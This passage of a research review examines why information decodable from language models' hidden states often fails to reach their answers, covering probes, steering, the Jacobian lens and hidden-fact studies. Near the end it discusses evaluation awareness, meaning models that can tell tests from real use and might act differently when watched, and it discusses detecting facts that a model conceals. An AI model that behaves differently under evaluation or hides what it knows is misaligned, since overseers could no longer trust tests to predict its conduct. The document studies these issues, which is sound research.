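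The models' final predictions suggest that much of the information about the unnamed objects reaches the output, where the right name ranks above most unrelated names but below some other word. When the study ranked the first tokens of the same 11 names by the probabilities that SmolLM2 gave them, the right name's average reciprocal rank across all 200 objects was 0.968. The 33 objects that SmolLM2 failed to name but matched to the right description must have averaged at least 0.81, even if the other 167 all scored 1. The same calculation gives at least 0.70 for Phi-3's 39 failures. However, these predictions come from a prompt with different examples from the one used to sort the objects.

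That other word could well be the name of a similar object. A model that calls a porcupine a hedgehog has the category right, and it might also answer correctly if asked whether the object is an animal or a tool. A planned analysis would have checked whether wrong answers were closely related to the right ones, but Cárdenas Piepereit didn't run it. Without that check, a naming failure doesn't show that the model has identified the exact object and lacks only the word.

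Hints could help distinguish these cases. Cárdenas Piepereit planned to give the models initial letters but didn't run this test either. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 16 open models, using factual questions. Supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token.

A hint also adds information, since someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with P might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the right first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and to which the model gave about the same probability. In the four models tested this way, confidence in the continuation was higher after the right token on 60–67% of questions, where chance would be 50%. For unnamed objects, the same comparison could use the first token of a similar object's name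 as the wrong token. Higher confidence after the right token would then be evidence that the model has information about the specific name, not only the kind of object.

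## Why information in hidden states may not reach the answer

Many layers lie between the hidden state researchers probe and the word a model writes, so a distinction can fail to reach the answer for several reasons. It may form too late for the remaining layers to use, or at a token the answer doesn't draw on. It may lie along a different direction from the one that determines the model's answer. The model may use it for automatic processing but not for reports. Or it may be too weak, compared with everything else in the hidden state, for the model to detect. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and researchers have mostly tested them on different tasks, so no single experiment decides between them.

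### Information that forms too late

The main evidence that the information forms late comes from Yuchi and colleagues, who tested seven open models on comparing numbers in different notations. Probes of the hidden states were far more accurate than the models' answers. The researchers trained a separate probe at every layer, which also showed where the information forms.

Some of the probes predicted a number's size from the hidden state at its last token. In Mistral 7B, the best layer gave a median error of about 2.3% on prompts with a fixed wording and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. Comparing these noisy estimates was no better than guessing when two numbers differed by less than about 15%. Other probes directly predicted which number was larger from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, and in four of the seven models they did much better on close pairs. Those four models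 probably compare the numbers internally instead of only storing their sizes.

The comparison becomes decodable in later layers than the sizes do. For scientific notation, Mistral's best size probes are also close to the last layer. Yuchi and colleagues suspect this is too late to help with the answer. In support, they found that models whose first three layers allowed better probes also answered more accurately. The probes' overall accuracies predict answer accuracy less well, with a correlation of 0.45 across the seven models.

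The correlation is based on only seven models, though. Two of them, Llama 2 and Mistral, scored about 50% because they almost always chose the second number, regardless of what their early layers contain. The two most accurate models are both from the Qwen family, so the correlation may partly reflect how Qwen was trained. Probes on the first three layers also do poorly in every model, so the answers probably don't depend directly on what those layers contain.

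A more direct test would be to copy a late hidden state, from which the comparison can be decoded, into an earlier layer and run the model from there. If the comparison normally becomes available too late to affect the answer, the answers should improve, because more layers can then use it. If they don't improve, the result would be harder to interpret, since earlier layers may not be able to use a state in the late layers' format.

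Lateness would also poorly explain why a model fails to report a category that forms early. The digit study comes close to such a case. Mistral's boundary at 10 appears in roughly the middle half of the network, which leaves about a quarter of the layers to use it. Gemma's boundary appears in a similar range of layers, but Gemma names the category.

Information can also be at the wrong token. In Cárdenas Piepereit's patching experiments, information about a described object seemed to move from the description to the end of the prompt between half and three quarters of the way through the network. If that step failed, the model would have the information but couldn't use it at the last token, where the answer starts. This is unlikely to explain the mixed-notation result, because the probes found the comparison at the last token. However, the probed prompt lacked the worked example that was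 included when the models answered.

### What fine-tuning shows

Yuchi and colleagues also trained the models on the comparison task in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning rewarded only the correct answer. The other version trained a probe at the same time and added its errors to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss

This pushes the model towards hidden states from which a linear probe can identify the larger number. The table shows the accuracy of the models' answers. "Distilled" models learned from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

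| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Average | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

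Ordinary fine-tuning closes most of the gap, but it may have taught the models a new way to compare the numbers, such as converting both to the same notation, instead of teaching them to use the information already in their hidden states.

Freezing most of the model would help distinguish these possibilities. If training only the last few layers raised accuracy as much as training the whole model, the information must already have been in the states that the frozen layers produced. Another test would compare two tasks of similar difficulty, where probes can decode the answer before training in only one. If the model learned both equally quickly, the decodable information probably didn't speed up learning.

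Adding the probe loss improves on ordinary fine-tuning by 3.2 percentage points on average, although the paper's abstract describes this as an improvement over the base models. The distilled Qwen model accounts for almost half of the total gain, and without it the average is 1.9 points. The probe's label is the same as the correct answer, so the probe loss trains the model on that answer a second time. The gain therefore does not establish Yuchi and colleagues' conclusion that better internal knowledge causes better answers. A suitable control would give the answer more weight in ordinary fine-tuning.

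Two further results fit poorly with the idea that the information forms too late. The model represents the numbers' sizes before it represents the comparison, but adding a loss for the sizes brought no improvement. The best place for the probe was 90% of the way through the network, although training it there also affects earlier layers. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they never changed the hidden states while the model was answering, so they don't know how it uses them.

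### Separate directions for knowing and saying

A model could also represent the right category throughout the network while a different direction controls what it says. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* looks for this in mathematics, using 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants that lack necessary information or contradict themselves. Given an unsolvable problem, a model can abstain by saying the problem has no solution, or it can fabricate one.

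The researchers took hidden states from 20 evenly spaced tokens of each response and trained two probes on them. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is solvable. The verbalization probe predicts whether the response treats it as solvable, as judged by a larger language model. Each score in the table is the probability that the probe correctly ranks a random pair of cases, one from each class, so 0.5 is chance. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they respond.

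| Model | Knowledge | Verbalization | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | 75° |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 | 70° |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | 62° |
| Qwen 3 4B Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 | 60° |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | 50° |
| Qwen 3 30B Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 | 52° |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | 68° |

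The angles that the paper takes as evidence of two distinct directions could also come from two noisy estimates of a single direction. If each probe pointed 60 degrees away from the same true direction, and their errors were unrelated, the cosine between the probes would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, almost exactly the value for Llama. Across the seven models, the cosine tends to be higher where the knowledge probe is more accurate (a correlation of 0.81), as expected if noise explained much of the difference between the probes.

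Training two knowledge probes on separate halves of the problems would show how noisy the probe directions are. The cosine of 0.255 between knowledge and verbalization would be strong evidence of separate directions if the two knowledge probes had a cosine of 0.9, but almost none if they had a cosine of 0.3.

The study also found that fabricated and abstaining responses differ more along the verbalization direction than along the knowledge direction. The labels made this result hard to avoid, because on unsolvable problems the verbalization probe was trained to distinguish these two kinds of response, while the knowledge probe was trained to give both the same label.

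The same difficulty affects the results on prompting. When a prompt hinted that the problem might be unsolvable, models abstained more often. In 19–55% of cases, only the verbalization probe changed its prediction, and in 7–18%, only the knowledge probe did. However, the researchers had trained the probes on responses to all the prompts together. A hint doesn't change whether a problem is solvable, so this trained the knowledge probe to give the same prediction however the prompt was worded. Its stability shows that the hidden states contain a direction largely unaffected by wording, but not that the model's knowledge stayed constant.

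Interventions are more informative. The study adds a probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state while the model writes:

h′ = h + m × α × w

Here α is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, so m = 1 adds a vector about as long as the state. The paper reports that such steering can make models abstain more appropriately. If steering along the knowledge direction alone changes the model's answer, then the knowledge does influence the answer, but normally too weakly. If only the verbalization direction has an effect, the knowledge is decodable but the answer may not depend on it.

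According to the same paper, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) found a direction that tracks whether a model believes a problem is solvable, but steering along it left the final answers unchanged. Lavi and colleagues (2026) chose directions by their effect on abstention instead of by probe accuracy, and could control abstention directly. The direction that best decodes a category may therefore work poorly for changing the answer.

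### The Jacobian lens

Another possibility is that models keep a limited set of representations ready to put into words and do most of their processing outside that set. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens to find this set. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model whose hidden states the researchers can read because they work at Anthropic, which built it.

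The lens works in four steps:

1. At a chosen layer, calculate how a tiny change to a hidden state would alter the final-layer hidden states at the same token and all later ones. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian matrix.
2. Average these matrices over many tokens in 1,000 prompts, which gives a single matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply a hidden state h by J to estimate its typical effect on the final layer.
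4. Normalize the result and multiply it by the model's readout matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

The averaging lets the lens detect words that the model could say but isn't about to say. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the readout didn't use the dimension that separated one-digit from two-digit numbers. If later layers copied that dimension into the other one in a tenth of all contexts, the averaged matrix would contain an entry of 0.1 for this connection, and the lens would register the category even in contexts where it doesn't affect the answer. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to h, so it would miss the category.

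At each layer, each token has a direction called its J-lens vector. The J-space consists of all positively weighted sums of a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states.

### Testing report and reasoning

In one reporting test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for soccer and rugby in the hidden states, the model answered "Rugby".

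The method selects directions for their effect on the model's words, which makes this result less surprising. The researchers therefore also built a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part separately at the same strength.

They ran a similar experiment on reasoning with an unstated step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing spider with ant in the model's hidden states changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer. The table compares the two experiments. The report experiment counted as a success if the new item was among the five most likely answers, while in the reasoning experiment the answer that fits the new concept had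 to be the most likely.

| What the researchers exchanged | Report | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept's vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the report test and 10–15% in the reasoning test. The last row suggests that the part outside it works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

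The reasoning results are stronger evidence than the report results, because the model never outputs the exchanged word. Exchanging the unstated concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, such as "8", by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. It also makes it less likely that exchanging "spider" changes the answer directly because its vector already contains some of "8".

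### Information in use but outside the J-space

The experiments most relevant to naming categories compare tasks that use the same information for different purposes. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for Spanish and French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. Results followed the same pattern across eight passages.

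In another experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters each line contains. Numbers were almost absent from the lens during this task, and swapping one number's vector for another's didn't change where the model ended its lines. When the model was asked for the line's length, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model used the information in both cases but placed it in the J-space only when it had to report it or reason with it.

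Grammatical categories behaved similarly. In one example, the context called for an adjective and the model predicted a suitable one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the model was asked for the next word's part of speech, the word did appear there, and the model answered correctly.

These models succeed when asked, so none of these cases is a dissociation, but they suggest how one could arise. A model might use a category in ordinary text but fail to bring it into the J-space when a question requires it. One could test this with the digit question, which Gemma answers and Mistral doesn't. If this explanation is right, the lens should show the right description in Gemma's middle layers but not in Mistral's. If the description also appeared in Mistral's, the failure would have to occur later, perhaps when the model matches the description to an option.

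Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space by deleting the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers. Accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. These tasks also require the model to report a category, so the result seems at first to contradict the explanation. However, the researchers kept the vectors for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, which probably included labels such as "positive".

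### Criticism and a partial replication

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single system. The lens selects directions that make words more likely, so the directions may have little else in common. This doubt matters for comparisons with human consciousness, the main subject of the commentary. It matters less for explaining why a model fails to name a category, because that explanation only requires that some representations are available for report and others aren't.

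Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for such a set persuasive. His team tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with mixed success. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak effect on the model's reports in the expected direction. Experiments on multi-step arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed. Nanda thinks the weaker model or mistakes in the replication may explain these failures. In two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unstated concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related vectors.

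Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich J-space, a less reliable one or none. This matters because most published dissociations come from models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

The lens also works poorly for concepts that no single token names. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text, appears in it as two separate words. Labels such as "needs outside information" would probably be even harder to recognize. Swapping the vectors for small number words often had no effect, either because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or because its representations of them don't match those tokens. A missing label in the lens is therefore only weak evidence that the model couldn't report the category. The researchers also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, and a full explanation of a failed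 report would need to include that cause.

### Decoders trained to describe hidden states

Some methods avoid the limit of single tokens by using a language model to describe a hidden state in full sentences. Patchscopes does this without training, while other methods train a decoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes LatentQA as fine-tuning a language model to put hidden states into words, so that people can ask questions about them. A natural-language autoencoder converts a hidden state into text and then tries to reconstruct the state from that text.

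These decoders can express relations between concepts, whereas the Jacobian lens returns only a list of words. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that the decoders are more likely to confabulate, that is, to produce claims the hidden state doesn't support.

The risk is especially serious for categories. If a hidden state encodes only that the input was the number 9, a decoder can use its own knowledge to add that 9 has one digit. A correct description then shows that the state identifies the number, but not that the original model separates numbers by length. Reconstructing the state from the description doesn't fully prevent this, because a description can contain false details and still have enough accurate ones for reconstruction to succeed. Nanda says he isn't confident enough in natural-language autoencoders to treat their descriptions as true accounts of what a state contains.

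As a control, researchers could give the decoder hidden states for the same input in contexts that assign it to different categories. For example, one prompt could state an invented rule that puts 9 in group A, and another could state a rule that puts it in group B. If the decoder named the right group in both cases from the state for 9 alone, it must have got that information from the state. Researchers could also give the decoder states from an untrained model and measure how often it produces an equally confident description.

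Even a faithful decoder wouldn't improve the original model's report. If it used one of Mistral's hidden states to name the length of a number, the decoder would be reporting the category, not Mistral. Like an accurate probe, it would show that the information is recoverable but wouldn't explain why Mistral's later layers don't recover it.

### Directions that are too weak

A category may be perfectly decodable from hidden states and still account for a tiny share of their variation. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether accounting for so little variation makes a category harder for a model to learn from examples.

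They began with the hidden states for a set of sentences and found their principal components. The first component is the direction along which the states vary most, the second covers as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. They then chose a component w and labelled each sentence according to which side of zero its hidden state h fell on:

label = 1 if w · h > 0, otherwise 0

The model received sentences with these labels and had to label a new one. The labels came from a linear rule applied to the model's own hidden states, so a linear probe could in principle recover them perfectly at that layer. The design therefore guaranteed that the information was present, which other studies have to establish.

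The main experiment tested eight instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on sentences from a dataset of everyday moral judgements. Additional examples improved accuracy much more for labels based on components 1, 2, 4 and 8 than for those based on components 32, 128 and 512. A direction that matched the dataset's own moral labels was also easy to learn. For components 32, 128 and 512, the two classes remained poorly separated in the final layer even after hundreds of examples.

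The researchers compared the models' answers with several simple learning rules. A prototype rule, which averages the examples in each class and assigns a new sentence to the nearer average, matched the answers best. A simplified calculation shows why such a rule has trouble with weak directions. Suppose the hidden states vary independently along each component, and the labels depend on one component with variance σ². With n examples per class, the two averages differ along that component, but they also differ by chance along all the others. The strength of the useful signal relative to this noise is then roughly

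signal / noise ∝ σ² √n

A component with a tenth of the variance would need about 100 times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. A probe can avoid this problem by giving a weak direction a large weight. Consistent with this, Xiong and colleagues found that more flexible linear rules, applied to the same final-layer states, could label the sentences more accurately than the models did. Some of the information therefore reached the last layer, but the models did not fully use it.

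This result is good evidence that a model can fail to use a distinction that is linearly present in its own states. It is weaker evidence about naming, because the labels didn't describe anything. Component 512 may not correspond to any property that people have a word for, and that alone could make the rule hard to learn. Comparing meaningful and meaningless labels with the same variance would separate the effect of meaning from the effect of variance.

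A weak signal also can't fully explain failed reports. In the digit study, the boundary explains more of the variance in distances in Mistral and Phi than in Qwen, but only Qwen names the category. In the Jacobian lens experiments, the small part of a concept's vector inside the J-space affected reports far more than the much larger part outside it. The two studies measure variance differently, but in both, whether a model reports information depends on more than how much variance that information accounts for.

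## What answers reveal about what a model knows

A model's hidden states can hold information that doesn't reach its answer, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the information. Correct answers are also limited evidence about the hidden states. Trott argues that a text-based test can't fully rule out that a model trained on text learned some other way to produce the expected reply. The same test could therefore measure one ability in people and a different one in a model.

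Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen 3 0.6B to tell whether a conclusion follows from a logic puzzle's premises or has been altered so that it doesn't. The probe ranked a valid conclusion above an altered one 96% of the time. Without the premises in the prompt, it still did so 82% of the time, presumably because many altered conclusions sound less plausible. A model could therefore judge many of them correctly without doing any logic. When the altered conclusion kept the same words and only swapped who did what, the figures were about 92% with the premises and 59% without them. Correct answers on these items are therefore much better evidence that a model uses the premises.

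### Recovering similarities from word choices

A model's answers carry some information about its representational geometry. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much by running more than 17.5 million trials of two tasks from psychology on eight instruction-tuned models. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the tasks used 5,000 common English nouns.

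In the forced-choice task, a model saw a cue noun and 16 other nouns, and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue had 313 trials, which together covered all the other nouns once. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and wrote five words it associated with the cue. It did this 126 times per cue. Both tasks therefore produced about 630 responses per cue.

For each task, the researchers then counted how often the model gave each response to each cue. They gave less weight to responses that were common for all cues and computed the cosine similarity between the weighted counts for every two cues. By this measure, "dog" and "wolf" are similar if the model picks the same companions for both, even if it never pairs the two. They then correlated these similarities with those between the model's hidden states for the same words. The table compares the results with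 three other predictors, averaged over models, layers and four ways of extracting the hidden states.

| Predictor of hidden-state similarity | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variance, but that is a lot to recover from answers alone. Forced choice also identified about 20% of a word's five nearest neighbours in hidden-state space, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

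Schiekiera and colleagues think forced choice does better because it makes the model consider every noun for every cue, so any two rows are easy to compare. In free association, the model can write any word, and two rows may have few words in common. The correlation for free association may therefore be low because the task yields less usable information from the same number of responses. It doesn't show that a model's spontaneous answers depend on some other organization of meaning.

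The researchers also tested how well the answers predict similarities between new words, by fitting a regression on pairs of nouns from 80% of the vocabulary and evaluating it on pairs from the remaining 20%. FastText, BERT and the hidden states of the other models together explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average and adding free association by 0.2, while the regression with all five predictors reached 58.7%. Most of the predictable structure is therefore common to all eight models, and a model's answers usually add little that is specific to it. The gain was much larger in some cases, reaching 15.9 points for Gemma 2 when the hidden states were averaged over many natural sentences.

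The hidden states of open models may therefore be a better guide to a closed model's word similarities than the closed model's own answers are. This holds only if the closed model resembles the open ones about as much as these eight resemble each other, which outside researchers can't check.

### Facts that a model ranks first but never produces

For facts, the best-known evidence that answers fall short comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks the possible answers to a question. Every correct answer is paired with every plausible wrong one, and knowledge is the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly:

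K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external one.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, three of which mentioned BMW. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gave eight pairs.

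| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 8 of 8 |

The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and another language model graded them. If the reference answer wasn't among them, the researchers added it. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions to recognize correct answers.

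The probe had a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7–9% of questions, depending on the conditions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

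This shows that the hidden states contain information that helps to recognize the answer once someone supplies it. Recognition is easier than recall, and people often spot a name in a list after failing to remember it. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers also brought only a modest practical benefit, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the missing correct answers.

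The probe may also have ranked the right answer first by distinguishing real people's names from invented ones, without connecting the name to the question. Many of the wrong answers could be invented names, especially for spouses, whereas the reference answer is a real person. Adding someone else's real spouse to the list would be a good control.

### Knowledge that is hidden only from the text

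Villuri and colleagues challenge the idea that such knowledge can be found only in the hidden states. They gave Qwen 3 models 600 valid conclusions and 600 altered ones and asked whether each followed from the premises. The smallest model answered "yes" all 1,200 times. But its margin, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", tended to be larger for valid conclusions. The last two columns below give the probability of ranking a random valid conclusion above a random altered one.

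| Model | Accuracy when restricted to "yes" or "no" | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's margins were on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the lowest ones gave "yes". Moving the cut-off from zero to a value the researchers fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mainly by moving the margins down until about half were below zero. The order of the items changed much less.

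This is direct evidence that a model's logits can contain a usable signal even when its answers are at chance, a possibility that Cacioli's digit study left open. An evaluator who saw only the smallest model's text would conclude that it can't judge validity at all, even though its logits contain most of what the probe found.

However, this result doesn't account for the findings on facts. K compares answers to the same question, so a constant bias toward "True" cancels out, and a misplaced cut-off can't lower K. The probe also did better than the probability of "True", which is an output score much like the margin. Rounding might explain a little of that advantage. In the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both had a probability of 0.980, and a tie counts as a failure. Comparing the logits would show whether the two scores were really equal.

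Villuri and colleagues also tested a case where a wrong answer probably does mean that the information is missing. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. After four to six moves, the smallest model's margin and probe scored only 0.54 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. After two or three moves, they scored 0.59 and 0.70, so the probe found some information that the margin lacked. The model answered "yes" every time in both versions, so its answers didn't reveal this difference.

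### Facts that need the right context

A model may also fail to produce a fact because the question gives it too little context. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this without using hidden states, which allowed it to include closed models. In the study, 13 models were asked about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in several ways. A fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the original text leading up to it, in at least one of two formats. It counts as known only if the model correctly answers all four of its test questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which band played its first gig there.

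GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without first writing out reasoning. The researchers conclude that these models' errors are mainly failures to recall facts they have encoded.

Much of that gap could come from the definitions. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, whatever the format, and the results are independent, it will pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time but all four of the others only 66% of the time. The same problem affects the finding that rare facts are nearly as well encoded as popular ones but much harder to recall. With pass rates of 95% for popular facts and 85% for rare ones, the difference would be 2 percentage points for encoding and 29 for recall.

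More convincingly, the models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. Reasoning also recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found a similar benefit by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how many questions each model got right at least once. Reasoning increased this number for all three models on both sets of questions, and sometimes nearly doubled it. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The repeated sentence contains no facts, so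 the model must already have had the information.

A fact that never appears in 1,000 direct answers could therefore still appear when the model reasons before answering. But reasoning can also produce false statements, and *Thinking to Recall* reports that these make a wrong final answer more likely.

A model may give a wrong answer because it was trained to conceal a fact or because training removed the fact, and the answer alone doesn't show which. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts a method for testing whether a suspect recognizes details of a crime. Its measure, computed from the model's hidden states, detects facts that the model conceals. After training that removes the facts, the measure falls to the level for facts the model never knew.

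### Telling tests from ordinary use

The gap between hidden states and answers matters in practice when the category is whether the model is in a test. Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave with real users, and the prediction may fail if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case from a 2026 Anthropic system card, a developer's report on a model and its testing. An outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of the model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. An evaluator would get no such warning from a model that made the distinction without mentioning it.

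Heidari and colleagues looked for a distinction that models represent internally but cannot name, using six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a difference vector from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. They then used the vector's direction to separate real chatbot conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer, the direction correctly ranked a random pair of prompts, one from each source, more than 70% of the time in every model.

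The models rarely mentioned the distinction. The researchers collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The correlation between a prompt's position along the direction and the reply's rating was below 0.19 for every model and layer.

That correlation couldn't have been very high, because few replies scored above 0. About 5.3% of Qwen 3 32B's replies did, so even if the direction had ranked all of these above all the others, the rank correlation would have been only about 0.39. For Nemotron, where 0.17% of replies scored above 0, the limit is about 0.07. Qwen's best correlation, 0.188, means that the direction ranked a reply that mentioned a test above one that didn't about 74% of the time.

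A comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the best random direction correlated with the ratings more strongly than the real direction did. In Qwen 3 32B, the best random direction's correlation was 0.134. But the researchers tried ten random directions at every layer and took the best, so the random directions had more chances to produce a high correlation than the real one did. All the prompts also came from one test, so the study can't show whether the direction predicts when a model would mention testing in a mixture of tests and ordinary requests. The link between the hidden states and what the models say may be weak, but this study doesn't measure it well.

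### Why separating the sources need not be awareness

Test questions and real users' messages differ in topic, style and length. Someone who had never heard of language-model testing could learn to sort them, and a program that counts words probably could too. Hidden states that separate them may therefore reflect only how the prompts are written. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite a warning by Devbunova (2026) that prompt format can produce such results.

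The matched pairs are a good precaution, because the direction can't come from differences in topic between the two sources. But the direction may still vary with style when applied to other prompts. For example, if prompts that mention an evaluator make a model predict formal language, the direction could separate formal text from casual text.

Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by rewriting test questions in the style of casual messages and users' questions in the style of a test. If a prompt's position along the direction depended on its style, the model would be separating formats. Even if the position depended on the prompt's purpose, the model would have to do more to be aware in any useful sense, such as use this information to decide how to behave.

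The best evidence that the direction has something to do with testing comes from pushing hidden states towards the evaluation side while four of the models wrote replies. In three of them, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, meaning that the models mentioned tests more often or more clearly. Results for Qwen 3 32B were irregular, and many of its replies were empty. But the strongest pushes were about as large as a typical hidden state, so the direction may not influence replies at its normal strength.

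### What it takes to know a category

Whether any of these models knows the category it fails to name depends partly on what "know" means. Under the most permissive definition, a model knows a category if someone can decode it from the model's hidden states. Villuri and colleagues use this definition with linear probes. The best argument for it is that a definition based on answers makes knowledge depend on the prompt. Four worked examples in the prompt raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, but its ranking of the conclusions barely improved. It would be strange to say that the examples taught it which conclusions are valid.

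A study of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters poses a problem for this definition. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states often did about as well as probes on the model's own. So one model's hidden states can be used to predict which questions a different model will get right, but hardly anyone would say that the first model knows this. Its hidden states probably reflect how hard the question is, and the models agreed on about 80% of factual questions. Where they disagreed, probes on a model's own hidden states did about 5% better on facts and no better in mathematics.

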